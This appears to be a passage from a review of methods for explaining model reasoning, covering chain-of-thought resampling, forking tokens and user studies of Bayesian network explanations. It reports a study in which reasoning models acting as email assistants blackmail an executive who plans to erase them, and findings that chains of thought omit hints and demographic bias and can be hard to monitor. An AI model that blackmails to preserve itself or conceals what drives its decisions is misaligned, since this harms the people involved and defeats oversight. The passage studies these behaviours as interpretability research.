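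The filter that removes paraphrases is a weak point. A program converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below the median for all pairs. The filter may treat "the answer is 19" and "the answer is 20" as the same thought. The estimate is also noisy when few replacements pass the filter. With ten, a share of 30% has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

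Bogdan and colleagues compared their results with a test inside the network. They stopped later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence and measured how the model's predictions changed. The two sets of effects were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20. The methods therefore agree somewhat but would often select different links between sentences.

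### Forks at a single token

A single word, not just a whole sentence, can change a model's answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such forking points in answers by GPT-3.5. At each token of an answer, they considered up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations for each. They then averaged the resulting answers, weighting each alternative by its probability.

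This gives one distribution of answers per token. To find sudden shifts, Bigelow and colleagues measured how far each distribution was from the first one and fitted a Bayesian change-point model to the distances. The model divides the series into segments, fits a straight line to each, and computes a posterior for the number and position of the breaks. They accepted that a break existed if the Bayes factor in favour of at least one break was above 9, which means a posterior probability above 90% if a break and no break are equally likely at the start.

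They analysed 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

| Task | Answers with at least one change point |
|---|---|
| Join the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that require several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics problems (AQuA) | 30% |
| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 27% |
| Write a story towards one of two endings | 7% |
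| Track a coin through several flips | 0% |

In one HotpotQA question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common answer among the possible continuations until the model wrote "Mia", the first name of another actress, Mia Sara. From then on, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Someone who saw only the end of the model's reasoning would conclude that it was certain, although it had been quite uncertain 34 tokens into its answer.

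Other forks are harder to interpret. In a problem about electricity use, the most common answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". A forking point shows where the outcome was decided, but the token there, like this bracket, may not express a reason that a reader could assess. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such forks may occur when a new token changes which hidden concept is most probable, as in the Bayesian account of in-context learning.

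Change points can also miss forks that the model did not take. The researchers therefore estimated the chance of completing an answer without choosing any token that would greatly change the distribution. If each of 20 tokens has a 5% risk of such a change, that chance is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The average chance ranged from 13% to 33% across the seven tasks. It was 20% in the coin task, even though no answer in that task had a change point.

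### Steps that the model restores

We learn little from replacing a step if the model writes the same thing two sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore also replace any similar sentence that reappears in a continuation. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds of replacement it takes before the idea stops reappearing. They then compare the original answers with those from continuations in which the idea never returns.

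The researchers applied this method to a test in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to erase it and is having an affair. For each of four large reasoning models, they took 20 reasoning chains that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003 nats. If two outcomes were equally likely, a change of 0.003 nats would raise the probability of one from 50% to about 54%.

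The small effect is evidence against a conclusion that readers of these chains might well draw, that the model resorted to blackmail because it wanted to survive. It does not rule that conclusion out, because the emails about the planned erasure remained in the prompt and could still influence the model without any sentence about survival. Macar and colleagues likewise describe this as a null finding, not as proof that self-preservation plays no part.

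Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects, but this is partly a result of how the effect is measured. A continuation that never mentions a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in a threat. Selecting continuations that omit the plan therefore also selects ones that were already leading to a different outcome for other reasons.

The effect of a replacement sentence also depends on its source. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives. Handwritten sentences and those taken from another chain hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. An edit may have little effect because it does not fit the context, even if the idea it expresses would otherwise have changed the outcome. The pattern was less clear for mathematics,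 where 32% of the model's own replacements had no effect on the text around them, compared with 9% of handwritten ones.

This takes a lot of computation. A chain of 144 sentences, with 100 continuations for each, needs 14,400 continuations, or around 30 million tokens if each continuation is as long as the text it replaces. Forking-path analysis used about a million tokens per answer, but the answers were much shorter. Macar and colleagues consider their method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model while it runs.

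### Few steps matter, and readers miss them

Du and colleagues generated 1,800 reasoning chains with each of three small Qwen3 models on problems from six mathematics benchmarks, and 50 continuations for each step. With 50 continuations, an answer's estimated probability has a standard error of 7 percentage points when it is near one half, so chance alone often makes neighbouring steps seem to differ. The researchers therefore looked for lasting jumps in the answer's probability. They counted a step as consequential if there was at least a 95% probability that it had changed the answer's probability by more than 10 percentage points.

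For the smallest model, without its extended reasoning mode, only about 2% of steps were consequential. These steps can be hard to recognise. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. Nothing changed the first time, but the second time it found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the probability of its final answer rose from 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues asked other language models to read the chains and identify the consequential steps. The best of these judges, scored on how many consequential steps it found and how many of its choices were right, reached about a ninth of the highest score that the noise in the data allowed. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of that limit on chains with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on chains with correct ones. Part of the difference may be that wrong answers often appear suddenly in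 the last step, which is easy to spot. The researchers did not test people, but a plausible text is a poor guide to which of its steps mattered.

They also report that the extended reasoning mode helped mainly by raising the share of chains that were likely to reach a correct answer from the first step onwards, from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. That conclusion seems too strong, because the estimated chance of success at the first step depends on all the reasoning still to come. A model that needs 200 steps but never makes a mistake would also have a high chance of success at step one.

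### Corrupting a step

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written steps by introducing an error into them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers, changed a number or inserted a false claim, deleted everything after the error and had the model continue. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model with 9 billion weights.

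| Task | Normal accuracy | Wrong answer after a corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the easiest task, the model usually continued as if the error were not there. The kind of error also differed between tasks, so Jia and Mu ran a further comparison. Changed numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on hard arithmetic problems, while false claims did so in only 6.5% of cases on the easy word problems. How hard the task is for the model therefore seems to matter much more than the kind of error.

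These percentages may understate how much the models use their own steps, since the errors were not ones the model would have written. Some may also be too high, because human annotators found that the model had ignored the error in 40% of one group of BIG-Bench Hard cases. The overall trend is more reliable. It agrees with earlier work by Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025), which Du and colleagues say found that chains tend to be faithful when a model needs them to perform well.

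### Influences missing from the text

Resampling measures how the text affects the answer, not the computation that produced the text. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours answer B, and the model then writes three arguments for B. Replacing the arguments might change the answer, so they would all score as important. But if the model wrote them because of the professor's opinion, they only partly explain the answer.

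Such omissions are common. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), cited by Jia and Mu, found that reasoning models that relied on a hint in the prompt mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Macar and colleagues studied how unmentioned hints work. They selected 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each question they took a chain of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of the chain into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, generating 100 continuations each time.

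The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many choices along the way. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. The gradual rise is weaker evidence of nudging than it seems, because Macar and colleagues chose chains that ended in the hinted answer. Transplanting more of any chain tends to make its final answer more likely, with or without a hint. A comparison with chains that reached the same answer without a hint would separate the effect of the hint from the effect of transplanting more text.

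They found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to invite job applicants to an interview. The researchers varied only the name on each résumé, and the model's chains of thought almost never mentioned gender or ethnicity. But the names affected which other considerations the model wrote down, and across eight résumés these considerations accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in how it treated Black women and white men. A reader of any one chain would see only ordinary remarks about experience and seniority.

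Researchers can detect an influence missing from the chain by changing the prompt instead. *Position*, an August 2026 argument for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a test of this kind. If a chain gives an applicant's debts as the reason for refusing a loan, researchers can lower the debts in the prompt and check whether the decision changes as the stated reason implies. This tests the explanation itself, but only for the factors researchers think to vary.

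Du and colleagues used resampling to study a small Qwen3 model's reasoning about 100 descriptions of moral conflicts, with and without a hint that favoured one verdict. The hint reduced the share of chains with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%, so in most cases with the hint, the verdict was nearly fixed before the model wrote anything. Siddharth Boppana and colleagues (2026) likewise found that models often continue to write reasoning long after the answer is fixed.

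*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the comparison tested only one type of hint. The paper also separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well someone reading the chain of thought can detect what the model is doing. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the model's chain of thought is less monitorable than its predecessor's. Resampling the chain cannot recover what a model leaves out, because it only replaces written steps.

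## Whether people understand models better with these explanations

People who read a model's chain of thought can rarely tell which steps mattered to the answer. Probabilistic explanations are supposed to help readers more, and researchers have tested some of them with doctors, engineers and members of the public. These studies measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse.

Suppose a doctor reads an explanation of why a network's probability of lung cancer rose to 0.489 after an abnormal X-ray. She may like the explanation and rate it as clear. She may be able to predict the network's output in other cases, for instance that confirmed tuberculosis would bring the probability back to 0.055. She may make a better decision about what to do next. She may also notice when the network is wrong. If one in five patients at her clinic has lung cancer, the probability after an abnormal X-ray should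 be about 0.80, and a good explanation would lead her to question the network's prior.

### What readers prefer

Sevilla and colleagues asked 25 of their professional contacts in computer science and engineering to compare three explanations of inferences in the ASIA network. One was a plain statement of how the probability had changed, with pictures of the network before and after. Another was the method of Kyrimi and colleagues, which sorts the important findings by whether they support the change, and the third was the factor arguments. Each participant saw two of three scenarios. The researchers excluded four people who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it.

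| | Plain statement | Supporting and conflicting findings | Factor arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 2.93 | 3.83 |
| Helped me understand (1 to 5) | 3.24 | 3.15 | 4.10 |
| Votes for the most helpful | 9 | 5 | 27 |

The factor arguments were about as easy to follow as the plain statement, and people felt they understood more from them. The statistical test treats all 41 votes as independent, although only 21 people cast them. If each person's two votes are counted as one opinion, about 14 of the 21 people preferred factor arguments. If all three methods were equally popular, 14 or more people would choose one particular method only about 0.2% of the time. The preference therefore seems real, at least among technically trained people looking at a small network.

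However, participants did not have to use the explanations to complete a task. Factor arguments represent the direction of evidence more reliably than its strength, and a participant who read that lung cancer had become "strongly more likely" could not tell whether "strongly" was accurate. Some participants found the step-by-step detail useful, and others found it excessive. When asked which methods to combine, participants gave 19 of 36 votes to factor arguments with the plain statement.

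*What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (Butz, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar comparison that used a detective story. Mark is dead with stab wounds, and Jane, who was at the scene, has testified that she had a knife. Twenty people saw four explanations of a Bayesian network for this case, as well as the network itself. The researchers presented the bare network as if it were another explanation method, according to *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks* (Butz, 2024).

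Surprisingly, eleven people said the bare network gave the most insight, compared with four for a method that describes possible scenarios and three for one that puts the most probable explanation into sentences. Twelve people had no doubts about the conclusion they drew from the scenarios, but the example came from the inventors of that method. Thirteen could not draw any conclusion from a table based on an earlier version of Kyrimi and colleagues' method. The table sorted information into "levels" that needed explaining.

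The survey recorded whether people thought they understood the network, so someone who confidently misread it would have counted as a success. *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022) argues that doctors will adopt an AI tool only if they are confident that they understand it. That is a reason to measure confidence as well as actual understanding.

### Questions with right answers

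*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) tested comprehension directly. It randomly assigned participants to see explanations in text, explanations in colours and animations, both, or neither. The 124 people who reached the main study earned 25 pence for each correct answer.

One of the two networks concerns Dermascare, a fictitious skin condition. A certain sunscreen can cause Dermascare directly, and using it is also a sign that someone has visited a beach that can cause the condition. Peeling skin may come from Dermascare or from a genetic mutation. Common sense was little help to participants because the researchers used two versions of each network with different correct answers.

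The explanations gave each finding's effect, measured as in INSITE by removing that finding while keeping the others. If another finding greatly changed that effect, they showed it both without and with the other finding. For example, they gave the effect of peeling with the mutation unknown, and then with it known.

Text, visuals, and the two combined all improved people's answers about how much a finding mattered, which routes its influence took, and how other findings changed its effect. The combination was better than text alone for questions about routes, and better than visuals alone for questions about the size of an effect. This is good evidence that people can learn to read explanations of explaining away, one of the hardest patterns in a Bayesian network.

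The result is weaker evidence that participants can predict the network for themselves, because the explanations displayed most of the answers. For example, participants who were asked how strongly the sunscreen acted through the beach could find "greatly increases" in the text or a dark green arrow in the picture. The group without explanations also couldn't add findings and watch the probabilities change, as such software normally allows. Only three of the 40 questions required people to extend an explanation of a route to a new finding, such as the patient having eaten ice cream sold at the beach. Nyberg and colleagues expected explanations to help less with these questions.

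The results also come from unusually persistent people. Another 55 recruits dropped out, ran out of time or failed to answer half of the tutorial questions correctly. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* tested explanations of a naive Bayes classifier online, and only 40 of 72 participants passed the attention checks. People who see an explanation at work may read it no more carefully than the people these studies excluded.

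Alvarez-Melis and colleagues studied weights of evidence by interviewing ten machine learning practitioners, who spent an average of 1.7 hours on the study. The practitioners used charts of weights to explain how a random forest had sorted news articles into six categories. Seven of the ten correctly explained how the classifier had ruled out the other categories in stages. Two gave wrong answers to other questions because they confused a negative weight with a negative value of the feature. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether people would have done as well with another kind of chart.

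### Priors, percentages and adverbs

Seven of the ten practitioners struggled with prior probabilities. On average, participants spent a third of the tutorial on this topic, and most then ignored the priors or used them incorrectly. They could still answer the questions in the main study where priors mattered, perhaps because the tool also displayed the resulting class probabilities.

Ignoring the prior can be a serious mistake. The abnormal X-ray has a weight of 2.80 for lung cancer, and a doctor who mistook that weight for the final log-odds would put the probability at 0.94 instead of 0.489. These practitioners worked with classifiers professionally, so doctors or patients may well need more help. A chart that begins with a bar for the prior and ends with the final probability would at least make the prior harder to overlook.

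Percentages can also be ambiguous. In one example from Kyrimi and colleagues, a patient has an 11% probability of coagulopathy, the clotting disorder, and the explanation describes this as a "14% INCREASE" over an average trauma patient. The increase must be relative, because subtracting 14 percentage points from 11% would give a negative probability. The average patient's probability is therefore about 9.6%, so the rise is about 1.4 percentage points. The explanation lists three findings as "very important" in support of this increase.

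When Sevilla and colleagues reproduced this method for their own comparison, they wrote that the probability of a patient not having bronchitis was "25.7% INCREASED", from 55.0% to 80.7%. Here the same wording means percentage points, and the relative increase is 47%. The wording may have contributed to the method's low ratings, although participants complained about other things, such as not understanding why the method left out some of the evidence.

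Adverbs have the same problem. Sevilla and colleagues choose them by the change in log-odds, while Nyberg and colleagues use the change in percentage points. If a finding raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds rise by 2.31, which counts as "strongly" in a factor argument, but the probability rises by only 0.9 percentage points. Neither choice is wrong, but a doctor who used both programs could easily misread one of them. Stating the change as "from 0.1% to 1%" avoids the problem.

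### Better decisions

In *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, Suermondt and Cooper tested whether INSITE's explanations improve medical diagnoses. Six anaesthesia residents and seven medical students each assessed ten cases. For every case, they read a short history and nine monitor readings, and wrote down the possible diagnoses and what they would do next. They then consulted ALARM, the patient-monitoring network, and answered again. In half of the cases, they could also ask INSITE to explain ALARM's conclusions.

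| Result | 65 assessments without explanations | 65 assessments with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Added a wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Became more confident | 19 | 31 |
| Became less confident | 10 | 4 |
| Rated the advice above "somewhat helpful" | 35 | 31 |
| Rated ALARM's model below "captures essence" | 14 | 24 |
| Rated the presentation above "clear" | 0 | 8 |

The most important result is the drop in new wrong diagnoses from seven to one. Suermondt and Cooper report a p-value of 0.03, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives 0.06. Both tests assume independent assessments, but each participant contributed ten. One student who often added speculative diagnoses could account for several of the seven, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

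The rise in confidence also depends on how it was measured. An anaesthesiologist judged confidence informally from changes in the actions that participants planned. When the researchers instead used four fixed categories of action, confidence rose in 24 assessments with explanations and 20 without, a difference that was not significant.

Participants did not find the advice more helpful when it came with explanations, but they were more likely to consider ALARM's model too simple. Suermondt and Cooper call this difference significant at p = 0.10, a looser standard than usual. If the difference is real, the explanations made participants more critical of the model in general but more confident about individual patients.

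Kyrimi and colleagues later ran a similar trial with 16 clinicians and ten trauma cases. Each clinician saw the network's prediction of coagulopathy alone for half of the cases and with an explanation for the other half. The explanations did not significantly increase trust in the prediction (p = 0.82), and the clinicians did not change their planned actions after consulting the network. Kyrimi and colleagues suggest that experienced clinicians follow standard steps for such patients whatever a program predicts.

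The explanations seemed to affect the clinicians' assessments. For patients who had coagulopathy, clinicians rated the condition as more likely when they saw an explanation (p = 0.048). For patients who did not have it, the researchers tested whether explanations lowered the ratings, and the p-value was 0.98. If that test was one-sided, as its wording suggests, a value this high means that explanations tended to raise these ratings too. The explanations may have raised clinicians' ratings for both groups, which is much less useful than helping them tell the groups apart. One clinician remarked that the weighting leaned towards coagulopathy.

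The trial also compared the explanations with the clinicians' own reasons. In 71% of responses, the explanation included at least half of the findings the clinician had considered important. But the score did not penalise additional findings, so an explanation that listed every observation would have scored 100%. Clinicians liked the short list of findings at the start but found the most detailed level too wordy.

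Two other experiments found clearer gains in problem solving, but they had people work with Bayesian networks directly. In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, members of the public who could use a program for building networks did better on complex probability problems than a group that had only general training in probability. *Individuals vs. BARD* tested a system that combines building networks with online training, group discussion and automatically generated explanations. People using the system did much better on simple problems than people using ordinary working methods, though the comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanations. People may learn more by building a network, which requires them to state their own assumptions, than by reading about someone else's.

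### Noticing wrong advice

The medical trials by Suermondt and Cooper and by Kyrimi and colleagues both used only cases in which the network was right. Suermondt and Cooper did this to avoid misleading participants, and they acknowledge that better performance in their trial therefore meant closer agreement with the computer.

Trials of this kind can't show whether explanations help people understand a model or just make them more likely to accept its conclusions. Suppose explanations make doctors accept a network's diagnosis in 95% of cases instead of 80%, whether it is right or wrong. If every diagnosis in the trial is right, the doctors' measured accuracy rises by 15 percentage points. But when the network is wrong, they catch only 5% of its errors instead of 20%. Suermondt and Cooper ask whether explanations would create false confidence in misleading conclusions or help users reject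 them.

A thesis by Orlowska suggests that clinicians often follow wrong advice when it comes with an explanation. Clinicians saw predictions about whether COVID-19 patients should go home or into hospital, explained with a Bayesian network, Shapley values or a decision tree. They followed the advice 86% of the time, although only 50% of the predictions were correct. If both figures refer to the same cases, the clinicians must have followed at least 72% of the wrong advice, even if all the advice they rejected was wrong. But the thesis compares the explanations only with one another, so these figures don't show whether the clinicians would have followed less of the wrong advice without an explanation.

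People may also start out too trusting. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (2025), non-expert participants often considered a network's predictions justified before they saw any explanation. Structured explanations then significantly increased their ratings of understanding and trust. Higher trust is an improvement only if the predictions are accurate, so a study of trust should also report the network's accuracy on the cases shown.

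Some studies include many wrong model outputs. In one of them, an image experiment by Yang and colleagues, explanations helped people only when the classifier was wrong. Without explanations, people were especially likely to assume that the classifier would agree with them on kinds of images they knew well. Experts may therefore find it especially hard to anticipate a model's mistakes in their own field.

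Errors have to be common in such studies to keep the number of assessments manageable. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 5% in the share of errors caught, a study would need more than 70 assessments of wrong outputs in each group. If the network were wrong in a tenth of cases, that would mean over 700 assessments per group, compared with 65 in the INSITE trial. Researchers can include more errors than normal, but participants may then become more suspicious than they would be at work.

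### Rudin's objection and a reply

In a 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin argues against explaining opaque models used for high-stakes decisions, partly because of the risk of over-trust. She argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it reproduced everything the model computes, it would be the model, and nobody would need the opaque version. Some explanations must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and a user usually can't tell which, so a plausible explanation can make a bad decision look well founded. Rudin also argues that developers should instead use models that people can read, which are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the features have a clear meaning.

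Alvarez-Melis and colleagues accept that explanations of complex models are partial, hold only near one input or rest on strong assumptions. But they note that opaque models are very widely used, and that the people who have to work with them still need some way to question the results. An imperfect explanation may also be useful if someone has measured how often it misleads. For example, X-rays miss some diseases and raise false alarms, but doctors still use them because they know roughly how often this happens.

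Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions and 100 are wrong. Its users find the explanation doubtful for 60 of the wrong predictions and 180 of the right ones. If they check these 240 predictions, they find 60 errors, compared with about 24 if they check 240 at random. The explanation is often misleading, since three quarters of these predictions are correct, but using it to choose which predictions to check more than doubles the number of errors found compared with checking at random.

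The reply depends on those measurements. Another 40 errors remain among the 760 predictions whose explanations looked convincing, so about one in 19 predictions with a convincing explanation is wrong. A user who knows this rate can decide whether the risk is acceptable instead of perhaps treating all 760 as safe. If explanations looked equally convincing for right and wrong predictions, they would provide no evidence about errors, and any confidence they added would be unjustified. The INSITE trial and the trauma trial could not provide such figures, because neither included a wrong prediction.

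A summary of ASIA's reasoning can be as misleading as a summary of a neural network's, so readable models do not remove the problem entirely. But a doctor who doubts the summary can look up ASIA's tables or change a finding and recompute the answer. The measured-error reply also does not answer Rudin's point about alternatives. If a readable model is equally accurate, having measured the 40 missed errors and 180 false alarms is a poor reason to keep an opaque one.
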